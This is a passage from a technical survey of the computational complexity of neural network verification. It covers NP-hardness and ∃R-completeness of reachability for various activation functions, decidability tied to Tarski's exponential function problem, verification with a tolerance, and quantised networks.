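therefore forces x to be a truth value, just as t = ReLU(2t − 1) did for ReLU.

Step 2 requires c and d for which f((c + d)/2) differs from the average of f(c) and f(d). For the logistic sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), c = −1 and d = 1 fail because σ is symmetric about the point (0, 1/2). But c = 0 and d = 2 work, since σ(1) is about 0.731 and the average of σ(0) and σ(2) is about 0.690. Suitable rational numbers exist for every continuous f that is curved on the interval. If the two values were equal for all rational c and d in the interval, repeated halving would show that f matches a straight line at a dense set of points, and so, by continuity, on the whole interval.

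That last step fails for discontinuous functions h that satisfy h(x + y) = h(x) + h(y) for all x and y, which exist by the axiom of choice. They satisfy the midpoint identity everywhere, so g is 0 everywhere. Their graphs are not straight lines, but on a segment between two points of such a graph, every point that divides the segment in a rational ratio is also on the graph. No interval is missing, so the gap argument does not apply. These functions are useless as activations, so in practice the theorem makes reachability NP-hard for every non-linear activation, provided the network may also contain identity nodes.

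### Why guessing a solution fails

NP-hardness is only a lower bound on the complexity. Both obstacles to using solutions as certificates in ∃R arise in networks whose nodes square their inputs. One node can force the irrational value √2, and a chain of n nodes can produce 2^(2ⁿ), which takes exponentially many bits to write in binary.

Checking a given input can be hard even when the input is short. A straight-line program starts from the number 1 and adds, subtracts or multiplies two earlier results at each step. Networks of squaring and identity nodes can carry out any such program. Deciding whether the program's final number is positive is a problem called PosSLP. Schaefer and colleagues give the third level of the counting hierarchy, a series of complexity classes based on counting solutions, as the best upper bound known in 2024. They expect that level to lie far above NP. So nobody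 has shown that one can check in polynomial time whether a given input to a squaring network leads to a positive output.

Functions like the exponential make this worse, because their outputs need not solve any polynomial equation with integer coefficients. Wurm (2024) remarks in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that it might then be impossible to determine which of two classes has the higher score, even for a single known input.

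### Polynomial activations are complete for ∃R

If the activation function is a polynomial with rational coefficients, reachability is in ∃R. The weighted sums, nodes and specifications can all be written as polynomial equations and inequalities, so the problem is to decide whether these have a common real solution.

For hardness, it is enough to express multiplication, since x + y = z, x · y = z and {1} together can spell out any polynomial equation. Squaring does this through the identity

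xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2.

Each multiplication takes three squaring constraints and some linear ones. A polynomial f of higher degree can first be lowered by taking differences, because f(x + 1) − f(x) has a degree one less than f. Repeating this leaves a quadratic expression, from which linear constraints isolate x². For the third and fourth powers, the results are

x² = ((x + 1)³ − x³ − 3x − 1)/3

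x² = ((x + 1)⁴ − 2x⁴ + (x − 1)⁴ − 2)/12.

Wurm concludes that reachability is ∃R-complete for every non-linear polynomial.

This works only if the curvature is inside the network. Suppose that the network has ReLU nodes and only the input specification is curved, for example because it allows all images within a Euclidean distance ε of a given image p. This problem is still in NP. After guessing the piece for each ReLU node, one has to find the point closest to p that satisfies a list of linear inequalities, which is a convex quadratic program and can be solved in polynomial time. Wurm notes that the usual proof of membership in NP fails here because the constraints are no longer linear, and speaks of crossing the gap between NP and ∃R. Wurm's September 2026 paper explains, in a similar case, why curvature inside the network has a different effect from curvature in the specification. Products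 inside a network feed into further products, while a single convex inequality in a specification is not used in any further computation.

### Hardness on an interval

Many activation functions are curved on only part of the line, or resemble a familiar function only there. To prove hardness for them, one needs an ∃R-complete problem whose variables stay within a fixed range. The standard choice is ETR-INV, which Mikkel Abrahamsen, Anna Adamaszek and Tillmann Miltzow used to show that placing guards in an art gallery is ∃R-complete. (ETR stands for "existential theory of the reals" and INV for "inversion".) An instance consists of variables between 1/2 and 2 and constraints of two forms:

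x + y = z and x · y = 1.

Inversion looks weaker than multiplication, but it yields squares, because 1/x − 1/(x + 1) = 1/(x² + x) and therefore

x² = 1/(1/x − 1/(x + 1)) − x.

The hard part of the completeness proof is to keep every intermediate value between 1/2 and 2.

A bounded range is enough because of the ball theorem. Miltzow and Schmiermann (2021) explain in *On Classifying Continuous Constraint Satisfaction Problems* that a solvable system of polynomial constraints always has a solution within some distance r of the origin, where r depends only on the length of the system. This distance can be enormous, but not much larger than the numbers that repeated squaring produces. To confine all variables to the range from −δ to δ, one sets ε = δ/r and replaces every variable x with X = εx. Sums keep their form, and xy = z becomes XY = εZ. The constant ε is extremely small, but repeated squaring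 can create it with few constraints. A sharper result holds for ETR-INV, which remains ∃R-complete when an instance with k variables confines each of them to its own interval of length proportional to k⁻ᶜ, for any fixed c.

Reachability is therefore ∃R-hard for any activation function that agrees with a non-linear polynomial on some interval, whatever it does elsewhere. One example is a ReLU with a rounded corner, which equals 0 for x ≤ 0, x²/2 for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and x − 1/2 for x ≥ 1. Its pieces are polynomials, so the problem is also in ∃R and hence ∃R-complete, however short the quadratic piece is. For ReLU itself, the problem is NP-complete.

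### Exponentials and the arctangent

The exponential function turns addition into multiplication. For positive x and y, the constraints x = eᵃ, y = eᵇ and z = eᵃ⁺ᵇ express xy = z. To multiply numbers of either sign, one writes each as a difference of two positive numbers and expands the product.

ELU is an activation function that equals x for x ≥ 0 and λ(eˣ − 1) for x < 0, where λ is a positive rational number. It provides the exponential only for negative exponents, but this is enough for ETR-INV. If x and y lie between 1/2 and 2, then xy = 1 holds exactly when

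there exist a ≤ 0 and b ≤ 0 such that eᵃ = x/4 and eᵇ = y/4 and eᵃ⁺ᵇ = 1/16.

Dividing by 4 makes all three exponents negative, and eᵃ = 1 + ELU(a)/λ for negative a. The same constraints work for e^(−|x|).

The arctangent gives inversion even more directly. For positive x and y,

arctan x + arctan y = 2 arctan 1 exactly when xy = 1,

because the two angles then add up to 90 degrees. Two nodes check the constraint, and a third, shared by all constraints, computes arctan 1.

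In November 2026, *Iterated Narrow Networks* restated Wurm's list of activations with ∃R-hard reachability. Besides the polynomials, the list includes the exponential function, ELU, e^(−|x|), the Gaussian e^(−x²), the arctangent and the Gallant–White cosine squasher, which joins two constant pieces by half a cosine wave. Reachability for these other functions is not known to be ∃R-complete, because nobody has shown that it belongs to ∃R. For the exponential function, it is not even known to be decidable.

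### One curved constraint is enough

The proofs so far rely on a special identity for each function. Miltzow and Schmiermann remove that need with a general theorem about CSPs over the real numbers. The language contains x + y = z, x ≥ 0, a constant x = δ, and one further constraint f(x, y) = 0 that meets these conditions:

- f is twice continuously differentiable near the origin, and f(0, 0) = 0;
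- its first and second partial derivatives at the origin are rational, and at least one of the first derivatives is not 0;
- the curve f(x, y) = 0 has non-zero curvature at the origin.

The CSP is then ∃R-hard. It is also ∃R-complete if f can be computed by a real RAM, an idealized computer that stores real numbers exactly. Only the proof of membership in ∃R uses this condition, so the hardness result still covers the exponential function, which a real RAM generally does not provide.

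The proof starts from a version of the ∃R-complete problem that uses addition and squaring, and scales all variables down to a tiny range around 0. On that range, the graph of f is almost a parabola, and its deviation from the parabola is small even compared with the squares. Miltzow and Schmiermann loosen the equations slightly to absorb the deviation. This is safe because distinct algebraic numbers with short descriptions cannot be arbitrarily close together, so a system with no exact solution also has no approximate solution within a small enough tolerance. The new instance has the same answer as the old one, though its solutions are different numbers. The proof does not define multiplication from f, and Miltzow and Schmiermann find it implausible that a complicated f could be used to construct √2, for instance.

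For the graph of a function h, we take f(x, y) = h(x) − y, and these conditions reduce to h(0) = 0, with h′(0) and h″(0) rational and h″(0) nonzero. An activation function σ need not pass through the origin, but we can shift it by using h(x) = σ(x + c) − σ(c). The number c may be irrational if a constraint such as σ(c) = 1/3 determines it, and a node with input c supplies the value σ(c). It is then enough to find a point c where σ′(c) and σ″(c) are rational and σ″(c) is nonzero.

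| Activation function f | Point c | f′(c) | f″(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| eˣ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian e^(−x²) | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| arctan x | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| ELU with λ = 1 | where ELU(c) = −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Softplus ln(1 + eˣ) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Swish x·σ(x) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x/√(1 + x²) | 3/4 | 64/125 | −2304/3125 |
| Logistic sigmoid σ(x) | where σ(c) = 1/3 | 2/9 | 2/27 |
| tanh x | where tanh(c) = 1/2 | 3/4 | −3/4 |

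Every function in the table therefore has an ∃R-hard reachability problem when identity nodes are available. For x/√(1 + x²), which is S-shaped like a sigmoid, the problem is ∃R-complete, because polynomial conditions describe the graph: y²(1 + x²) = x², with x and y of the same sign. ReLU fails the test because its second derivative is 0 wherever it exists. If ReLU passed, its reachability problem, which is in NP, would be ∃R-hard, and NP would equal ∃R.

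The complexity of verifying GELU networks is less clear. GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Its second derivative at 0 is √(2/π), which is irrational, so the theorem does not apply at the obvious point. Miltzow and Schmiermann wonder whether algebraic derivatives would be enough, but √(2/π) isn't algebraic either. Verification is at least NP-hard by the chord argument, and it would be surprising if one irrational number made it easier for GELU than for Swish, which has a very similar graph.

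A second theorem replaces the equation f(x, y) = 0 with two inequalities, one curved in each direction, and again shows ∃R-completeness under the same conditions. In some of these cases, no explicit definition of multiplication is known. Miltzow and Schmiermann offer ten euros to the first person who finds one that uses only xy ≥ 1, x² + y² ≥ 1 and linear constraints.

If every constraint is an inequality that describes a convex set, the problem is a convex program. Good approximation algorithms exist for convex programs, so ∃R-completeness would be a big surprise. When the activation f is convex, as eˣ and softplus are, replacing y = f(x) with y ≥ f(x) at every node gives a convex relaxation of the verification problem, the curved counterpart of the triangle relaxation for ReLU. Using y ≤ f(x) instead gives an NP-hard problem that may or may not be ∃R-complete.

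### The logistic sigmoid and tanh

The published record is unclear on whether reachability is ∃R-hard for networks with logistic sigmoid or tanh activations. In 2023 Wurm announced ∃R-hardness for "various sigmoidal functions", meaning functions such as the arctangent. For the logistic sigmoid and tanh, only NP-hardness had been proved, and their relation to ∃R was open. In September 2026 Wurm included "the usual sigmoidal activations" among those with ∃R-hard reachability, but cited earlier work instead of giving a new proof. The list of such activations in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, published two months later, still contains neither function.

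The last two rows of the table settle the question: reachability is ∃R-hard for both. There is also a direct reduction from ETR-INV, which needs no approximation and can be checked by hand. It represents a number x between 1/2 and 2 by an input s with

σ(s) = (3x − 1)/6,

a value between 1/12 and 5/6. Let c be the number with σ(c) = 7/8, so that eᶜ = 7. Because eˢ = σ(s)/(1 − σ(s)), adding c to s multiplies this ratio by 7. Solving for the new sigmoid value gives

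σ(s + c) = 7σ(s)/(1 + 6σ(s)) = (7/18)·(3 − 1/x).

The second node's output is thus a linear function of 1/x. An instance of ETR-INV with variables x₁, …, xₖ becomes a network as follows.

1. The inputs are s₁, …, sₖ and c.
2. The nodes compute yᵢ = σ(sᵢ) and wᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c) for every i, and v = σ(c).
3. The output specification contains v = 7/8 and 1/12 ≤ yᵢ ≤ 5/6 for every i.
4. Each constraint xᵢ + xⱼ = xₗ becomes yₗ = yᵢ + yⱼ + 1/6.
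5. Each constraint xᵢ · xⱼ = 1 becomes 21yⱼ + 27wᵢ = 28.

For example, xᵢ = 2 and xⱼ = 1/2 give wᵢ = 35/36 and yⱼ = 1/12, so 27 · 35/36 + 21/12 = 28. Any solution of the instance determines inputs that meet the output specification, and any such inputs determine a solution.

This network has a single layer of sigmoid nodes, which are also its outputs. The general translation from constraints to layered networks needed identity nodes to carry values past the sigmoid, but here every number is read from a sigmoid node, so verification is ∃R-hard even for networks with only sigmoid nodes. The reduction also needs no input specification. If the inputs must be bounded, −3 ≤ s ≤ 3 for every input is wide enough, since the inputs used lie between −ln 11 ≈ −2.40 and ln 7 ≈ 1.95. The reduction can be adapted to tanh by substituting σ(s) = (1 + tanh(s/2))/2, which halves the weights and changes the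 coefficients in the specification.

An NP algorithm for exact reachability in sigmoid networks would therefore prove NP = ∃R. Unless the two classes are equal, no polynomial-time algorithm can translate these instances into mixed-integer linear programs, although this is possible for ReLU networks. The reduction depends on exact equations between outputs, so it does not prove hardness when the specification allows a margin of error.

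### Activations beyond semilinear that stay in NP

Wurm's 2023 work also left open whether reachability can be in NP for an activation function that is not semilinear. The floor function shows that it can, through mixed-integer linear programming. There is a continuous example as well, the distance from x to the nearest integer, whose graph is an endless zigzag. The constraint y = f(x) holds exactly when some integer n satisfies

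−1/2 ≤ x − n ≤ 1/2 and y = |x − n|.

Guessing the sign of x − n for each node leaves a mixed-integer linear program, so the problem is in NP. It is also NP-hard because the function is continuous and not affine.

Both examples consist of infinitely many straight pieces. There seems to be no known example with a curved arc. If NP and ∃R differ, Miltzow and Schmiermann's theorem allows one only if the function lacks a continuous second derivative on its curved parts, or has an irrational first or second derivative at every curved point that constraints can single out.

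Combining two activation functions can also make reachability harder than either does alone. Reachability is NP-complete with floor nodes alone and ∃R-complete with squaring nodes alone. Miltzow and Schmiermann point out that the problems they study would become undecidable if a constraint could force variables to be integers. A network with both kinds of node can impose this constraint by requiring x to equal its own floor, and it can use squaring to multiply integers. Deciding reachability then includes deciding whether a polynomial equation has an integer solution, which no algorithm can do for every equation.

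## Sigmoid, tanh and exponential activations: decidability and verification with a tolerance

Reachability is undecidable for networks with both floor and squaring nodes because these networks can single out the integers. Networks with sigmoid, tanh or exponential nodes cannot, but nobody has found an algorithm that decides reachability for them. Whether one exists depends on a long-open question in logic about the function eˣ. For sigmoid and tanh, the problem becomes decidable if the verifier may accept constraints that are violated by a very small amount.

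Exponentials also occur in output layers. Bollig defines softmax, which turns the scores x₁, …, xₙ of a classifier into probabilities by dividing each e^(xᵢ) by the sum e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ). Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so a verifier can drop it if the specification only compares classes, but must keep the exponentials if the specification requires a probability of at least 0.9.

### Tarski's exponential function problem

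In a 1951 work, Tarski gave an algorithm that decides whether a statement about real numbers is true, provided the statement uses only addition, multiplication, ≤, "and", "or", "not", "there exists" and "for all". He asked whether an algorithm still exists if the statements may also contain eˣ, a question known as Tarski's exponential function problem. Reachability for sigmoid networks is a special case, since y = σ(x) is equivalent to (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ.

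Tarski's method removes the quantifiers from a statement one at a time. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) recall in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* that this fails with eˣ, because some formulas have no equivalent without quantifiers. Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that every formula still has an equivalent whose only quantifiers are "there exists", all at the front. Together with an earlier theorem on exponential equations, this implies that a formula with eˣ can only define sets of numbers that consist of finitely many intervals and points. The integers are not such a set, so the usual proof of undecidability, which defines the integers with a formula, does not work for eˣ. It does work for the sine function, because the only p between 3 and 4 with sin p = 0 is π, and x is an integer exactly when sin(px) = 0. Reachability is therefore undecidable for networks with sine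 and squaring nodes.

In 1996, Angus Macintyre and Wilkie gave a conditional answer to Tarski's question by proving that the theory of the real numbers with eˣ is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds. For real numbers, the conjecture states that if n numbers are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least n of these numbers and their exponentials are algebraically independent, meaning that together they satisfy no nonzero polynomial equation with integer coefficients.

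A network of two eˣ nodes in a row shows why Schanuel's conjecture matters here. It turns the input 1 into e and then into e^e, which is about 15.154. To check the output specification y = p/q for some fraction p/q, one can compute more and more digits of e^e and answer no as soon as they differ from those of p/q. If the two numbers were equal, the computation would never end. Schanuel's conjecture, applied to the numbers 1 and e, rules this out: if the conjecture is true, e^e is irrational and the computation always stops. Any answer it gives is correct even if the conjecture is false. According to *On the Decidability of Monadic Theories of Arithmetic Predicates* (2024), the general algorithm of Macintyre and Wilkie also needs the conjecture only to guarantee that it stops.

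Berarducci and Gallinaro give a new proof that leads to a simpler algorithm. Their axioms describe an ordered field in which every non-empty bounded set that a formula can define has a least upper bound, with a function exp that satisfies exp(0) = 1 and is its own derivative. If Schanuel's conjecture holds, these axioms prove or refute every statement, so an algorithm can decide a statement by listing all proofs until it finds one of the statement or its negation. The axioms are true of the real numbers, so the algorithm never gives a wrong answer. The conjecture was still unproven in June 2026.

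Macintyre and Wilkie showed that the theory with eˣ is decidable exactly when a weaker form of Schanuel's conjecture is true, so proving that any algorithm decides the theory would also prove this number-theoretic conjecture. *Characterizing decidability in a quasianalytic setting* (2010) recalls a related objection, that deciding even quantifier-free statements would require answering many difficult open questions about transcendental numbers.

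### One layer of sigmoid nodes

For sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, reachability is decidable without any conjecture. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, by Isac, Zohar, Barrett and Katz, credits this result to Ivanov and colleagues. A change of variables explains it. Let q be a common denominator of all the weights, biases and coefficients, and replace each input xᵢ with uᵢ = e^(xᵢ/q). Every exponential in the network then becomes a product of powers of the uᵢ and of the constant c = e^(1/q). With q = 2, for example,

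e^(x₁/2 − x₂ + 3/2) = u₁ · u₂⁻² · c³.

The inequalities of the input specification become inequalities between such products. The result is a statement about polynomials with one unusual constant, c. Tarski's method reduces it to the signs of finitely many polynomials in c with integer coefficients. Since e is transcendental, none of these polynomials is 0 at c unless all its coefficients are 0, so computing enough digits of c determines every sign.

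The argument fails for deeper networks because the outputs of sigmoid nodes appear in exponents, which produces numbers such as e^σ(1), and knowing that e is transcendental no longer helps. It also fails for a single layer that contains identity nodes, because the specification can then compare x with σ(x), and the change of variables turns x into a logarithm. There is therefore no conflict with the equivalence theorem, which uses identity nodes to convert every network into one with a single hidden layer.

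### Encoding an exponential constraint in a network

Isac and colleagues consider networks with four activation functions: ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and

NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

Verification of these networks is decidable exactly when Tarski's exponential function problem has a positive answer. A tanh node translates into the exponential constraint (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)·y = eˣ − e⁻ˣ, and an NLReLU node into e^y = ReLU(x) + 1.

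The other direction has to express eˣ using only the four activations and linear constraints. It is enough to express y = ln x, since this is the same as x = e^y. If x is at least 1, then ln x = NLReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, the proof uses three nodes and one linear equation:

x = σ(a), x = tanh(b), c = NLReLU(x), y = a − 2b + c.

The specification fixes the outputs of the sigmoid and tanh nodes, which forces their inputs to be

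a = ln x − ln(1 − x)

2b = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x).

Subtracting 2b from a cancels ln(1 − x) and leaves ln x − ln(1 + x). The NLReLU node then adds ln(1 + x), so y = ln x. For x = 1/2, the values are a = 0, b ≈ 0.5493 and c ≈ 0.4055, so y = a − 2b + c ≈ −0.6931, which is ln(1/2). Once exponentials can be expressed, so can multiplication, as in the ∃R-hardness proofs.

A verification question uses only "there exist", while Tarski's problem also allows "for all", so the theorem links the existential fragment of the theory of these networks to the full theory with eˣ. Wilkie's theorem guarantees that every formula with eˣ has an existential equivalent, but Isac and colleagues knew of no method for computing it. They therefore used the function e^(1/(1+x²)) instead of eˣ. Macintyre and Wilkie had shown how to compute existential equivalents for formulas with this function, and that an algorithm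 for deciding its theory would yield one for the theory with eˣ.

NLReLU is an uncommon activation, and the proof's authors hoped to remove it. In fact sigmoid nodes are enough if identity nodes are available. The inversion constraint from the ∃R-hardness proof defines 1/x for x between 1/2 and 2, and this yields multiplication on any fixed bounded range. Two further steps complete the encoding:

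1. The exponent w = 1/(1 + x²) lies between 0 and 1, and v = e^w holds exactly when (1 − σ(w))·(1 + v) = 1. Both factors are bounded.
2. The variable x itself may be large. Write every variable as a fraction X/T, where X lies between −1 and 1 and T = σ(s) is the same for all variables. The constraint xy = z becomes XY = ZT, and w(1 + x²) = 1 becomes w(T² + X²) = T², so all products are again bounded.

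Any solution fits this form once T is small enough, and σ(s) takes every value between 0 and 1 but never 0. An "or" in the original statement splits it into several reachability questions. Deciding reachability for sigmoid networks with identity nodes is therefore already equivalent to Tarski's problem. The same holds for tanh, which is a rescaled sigmoid.

### Specifications with "or" and "not"

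The second theorem of Isac and colleagues allows output specifications that combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". It reduces verifying such a specification to deciding whether the single output of a new network can be at least 0. The new network has one extra input ε, with 0 < ε ≤ 1, and its size is proportional to the combined size of the original network and the specification. The construction adds nodes step by step. In the table, p and t are the values already built for the conditions P and T: P holds when p ≥ 0, and T holds when t ≥ 0.

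| Condition | Value that must be at least 0 |
|---|---|
| c₁y₁ + … + cₘyₘ + b ≥ 0 | c₁y₁ + … + cₘyₘ + b |
| P and T | −ReLU(−p) − ReLU(−t) |
| not P | −p − ε |

The extra input handles strict inequalities, because p < 0 holds exactly when p ≤ −ε for some positive ε.

The published proof has a gap in its treatment of "or", which it rewrites as "not (not P and not T)". The rules then give the value

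ReLU(p + ε) + ReLU(t + ε) − ε.

For p = t = −0.1 neither condition holds, but with ε = 1 the value is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. A classifier in which two wrong classes always stay 0.1 below the right one would therefore cause a false alarm. Moving each "not" inward until it applies to a single inequality, and then using the maximum t + ReLU(p − t) for "or", repairs the construction. Lowering ε can then only make the conditions easier to satisfy, and the theorem holds as stated.

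Isac and colleagues combine this reduction with an earlier result that computing a network's largest output up to a given error is NP-complete for activations with bounded slope, such as ReLU and sigmoid. Every linear verification question for such networks therefore reduces to a problem whose approximate version is NP-complete, even if the exact version has no algorithm. The earlier result allows an error only in the final output, and they left open how this relates to allowing an error at every node.

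### Verification with a tolerance

In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm define an approximate decision problem. An instance consists of a network, the two specifications and a rational number δ > 0. The verifier measures how far each possible output is from the region that the output specification describes.

- If some allowed input gives an output within δ of the region, the answer must be yes.
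- If every allowed input gives an output more than 2δ away, the answer must be no.
- In all other cases, either answer is acceptable.

For example, take a single sigmoid node y = σ(x) with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the output specification y ≥ 0.75. The largest output is σ(1) ≈ 0.7311, so the exact answer is no, and the network misses the specification by about 0.0189. The required answer depends on δ.

| δ | Yes required up to a miss of | No required above a miss of | Answer for a miss of 0.0189 |
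|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | yes |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | either |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | no |

With δ = 0.01 the instance lies in the undecided band, and two correct verifiers may disagree about it.

Bournez and colleagues prove that this problem, restricted to instances outside the band, is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid, GELU, Swish and ELU, even if no layer has more than six nodes. With the tolerance, the problem therefore has the same complexity for all five functions, whereas the exact problem has been proved ∃R-hard for the other four but not for GELU.

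### Why a short input is enough

Membership in NP requires a short certificate for every yes-instance. If some input x gives an output within δ of the region, a sufficiently accurate rounding of x serves as the certificate, even if x has irrational coordinates.

The required accuracy depends on how much the network can magnify a change in its input. Each layer magnifies a change by at most the largest slope of its activation function times the largest sum of absolute weights entering a node. The product K of these bounds over all layers limits the magnification of the whole network. The sigmoid has slope at most 1/4, so if the absolute weights entering each node sum to at most 40, each layer magnifies a change by at most 10. For ten such layers, K is at most 10¹⁰. With δ = 0.01 and one output, rounding each input to 13 decimal places then changes the output by less than δ/4.

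K can be exponentially large, but its number of digits is polynomial in the size of the instance, and so is the number of decimal places needed. The rounded input must still meet the input specification. This is easy to ensure if the allowed inputs form a box. For other bounded regions, one can write x as a weighted average of corners and round the weights, which keeps the point inside the region. Bournez and colleagues instead obtain a short input by approximating the network with a ReLU network and using the short solution of a linear program.

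The verifier then computes the output for the short input with an error of at most δ/4 and accepts if the result is within 3δ/2 of the region. In a yes-instance, the computed distance is at most δ + δ/4 + δ/4 = 3δ/2, where the two δ/4 terms account for rounding the input and computing the output. In a no-instance, the computed distance exceeds 2δ − δ/4 = 7δ/4, so the verifier rejects. The exact problem has no such cut-off because its yes-instances and no-instances can lie arbitrarily close together.

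The argument relies on activation functions with bounded slope. The slope of eˣ is unbounded, and a chain of eˣ nodes can produce values like e^(e^(e^⋯)), in which case even the number of digits of K is too large.

### Why the problem stays NP-hard

Verification remains hard with a tolerance because some NP-hard families of ReLU networks have a wide gap between their yes-instances and no-instances. In the clause-counting network from the 3SAT reduction, for example, the gap is 1. Replacing its ReLU nodes with approximations built from sigmoid nodes does not change the answer if the total error is well below 1.

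The bound of six comes from applying this idea to ReLU networks with four nodes per layer, whose verification is NP-hard as well. Two nodes at a time approximate a ReLU, and four more copy the stored values from layer to layer. A sigmoid node can copy a number approximately because its graph is almost straight near 0:

x ≈ (4/h)·(σ(hx) − 1/2) for small h.

With h = 0.01 and x = 1, the right side is about 0.99999. The tolerant problem is therefore hard even without identity nodes, which the translation from exponential constraints needed to carry exact values.

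### Exact answers and tolerant answers

The answer to the exact question can depend on differences that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds away. Take y = σ(x) with 0 ≤ x ≤ 40 and the specification y ≥ 1. The exact answer is no, since the sigmoid never reaches 1. But σ(40) is only about 4·10⁻¹⁸ below 1, and standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, so a proof that the output stays below 1 does not hold for the program that runs. A tolerant verifier with δ = 0.01 must answer yes, which is more useful here because it warns that the output may reach 1 in practice.

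If the output specification describes an error, a tolerant "no" proves safety, because it rules out every output within δ of the error region. A tolerant "yes" only means that some output comes within 2δ of the region, so it may be a false alarm. To check whether the error is real, one can shrink the region by 2δ on every side and ask again. In the earlier example, a "yes" for y ≥ 0.75 + 2δ proves that 0.75 is reachable. If the original question gets a "yes" and the stricter one a "no", the exact answer remains unknown. Specifications that contain an equation, like those in the ∃R-hardness proofs, leave no region after shrinking, so no tolerant answer can confirm that a network meets them.

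Repeating the original question with δ halved each time decides many more instances. If the set of allowed inputs is bounded and the network is safe, its outputs stay a positive distance from the error region, and the answer becomes no once 2δ is smaller than that distance. If the network can produce an error, the answer is yes every time and the procedure never ends. When an output only touches the boundary of the region, the stricter question does not help either, however small δ is. Deciding such a case requires proving that two numbers are exactly equal, as with e^e and p/q.

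## Networks with finite-precision arithmetic

A computer stores each number in a limited number of bits, so each node of a network on real hardware can take only finitely many values, such as 256 in an 8-bit format. Engineers often choose low precision because quantisation (rounding the weights and intermediate results to a few bits) saves memory and computing time. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) mentions a Tesla driving computer designed for 8-bit networks.

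In finite-precision arithmetic, every activation function can be represented by a finite table. A verifier can in principle try all inputs, so reachability is decidable even for sigmoid networks, regardless of how Tarski's exponential function problem is resolved. How long the search takes remains open.

### When the finite-domain theorems apply

The dichotomy theorem of Bulatov and Zhuk shows that every CSP with a fixed finite domain and a fixed finite constraint language is either in P or NP-complete. For the theorem to apply to networks, all instances must use the same number of bits, and every node and every condition in a specification must come from one finite list of relations. In an 8-bit format, for example, a node with two inputs has two weights and a bias, so there are at most 256³ (about 17 million) relations for a given activation function and rounding rule.

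A polynomial-time algorithm for the CSP also solves reachability. Conversely, if the CSP is hard, then so is reachability, provided that specifications can require two values to be equal. This condition matters because a CSP may use one variable as the output of several constraints, whereas each value in a network comes from a single node.

The smallest case has the values 0 and 1 and the step function, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum is at least 0 and otherwise 0. Three useful nodes are:

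| Node | Weighted sum | Allowed tuples (inputs, then output) |
|---|---|---|
| AND | x + y − 2 | (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,1) |
| OR | x + y − 1 | (0,0,0), (0,1,1), (1,0,1), (1,1,1) |
| NOT | −x | (0,1), (1,0) |

Three Horn clauses define the AND relation: "x and y imply z", "z implies x" and "z implies y". A CSP with AND nodes alone is therefore in P, even if the specifications fix some values to 0 or 1. NOT is easy by itself too, since it is the linear equation x + y = 1 modulo 2. But the two relations together fit none of Thomas Schaefer's six tractable cases:

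| Tractable case | Relation that violates it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All 0s allowed | NOT | (0,0) is missing |
| All 1s allowed | NOT | (1,1) is missing |
| Horn clauses (minimum) | NOT | (0,1) and (1,0) give (0,0) |
| At most one negated variable (maximum) | NOT | (0,1) and (1,0) give (1,1) |
| Clauses of two variables (majority) | AND | (0,1,0), (1,0,0) and (1,1,1) give (1,1,0) |
| Linear equations (sum modulo 2) | AND | (0,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,0,0) give (1,1,0) |

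By Schaefer's theorem, a single weight of −1 makes the CSP NP-complete. Actual networks with a very simple specification are also hard to verify, by a reduction from 3SAT. The clause "a or b or not c" fails exactly when not a, not b and c are all 1. Two AND nodes test for this, and a NOT node then gives the clause's value. Further AND nodes combine all the clauses into one output, which can be 1 exactly when the 3SAT formula is satisfiable.

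### The same nodes with different specifications

If a network contains only AND and OR nodes and its inputs are free, a specification that requires one or more outputs to be 1 can always be satisfied, because setting every input to 1 makes every node output 1. If the specification also fixes some inputs, evaluating the network once with all the other inputs set to 1 shows whether it can be satisfied, since raising an input can never lower an output.

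The problem becomes hard when one output must be 1 and another must be 0. Take two inputs a and a′ and demand

OR(a, a′) = 1 and AND(a, a′) = 0.

The first condition rules out two 0s and the second rules out two 1s, so a′ must be the opposite of a. With such a pair for every variable in a 3SAT formula, the clause "a or b or not c" becomes the OR of a, b and c′. AND nodes then combine everything that must be 1 into an output P, and OR nodes combine everything that must be 0 into an output Q. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some input gives P = 1 and Q = 0.

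Requiring the output to be 1 adds the relation {1} to the CSP. The tuple of all 1s still satisfies every relation, so the second of Schaefer's cases applies. If {0} is also added, the all-1s tuple no longer satisfies every relation, and that case no longer applies. The all-0s case fails too, because {1} does not contain 0, and none of the remaining four cases covers both AND and OR.

Verifying linear specifications can be hard even without activation functions. If d is the smallest positive number in a fixed-point format, the condition 0 ≤ x ≤ d allows only the values 0 and d, whereas over the reals it allows a whole interval. When a, b and c are restricted in this way, the inequality a + b + (d − c) ≥ d expresses the clause "a or b or not c". Reachability is therefore NP-hard for networks of identity nodes, although over the reals the same problem is a linear program. In *The Complexity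 of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) compare this effect to the difference between linear and mixed-integer programming.

Verification remains easy for some finite-precision networks. If k-bit integers wrap around on overflow, identity nodes with integer weights compute linear expressions modulo 2ᵏ. When the specifications contain only equations, a form of Gaussian elimination solves the verification problem in polynomial time. This method fails if the specifications contain inequalities or if the hardware replaces values that are too large with the largest representable number.

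### Translating binarised networks into formulas

In a binarised network, the weights and node values are mostly −1 or 1. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan et al., 2017) translates such networks node by node into exactly equivalent propositional formulas. A SAT solver, which determines whether a formula can be satisfied, can then verify the networks.

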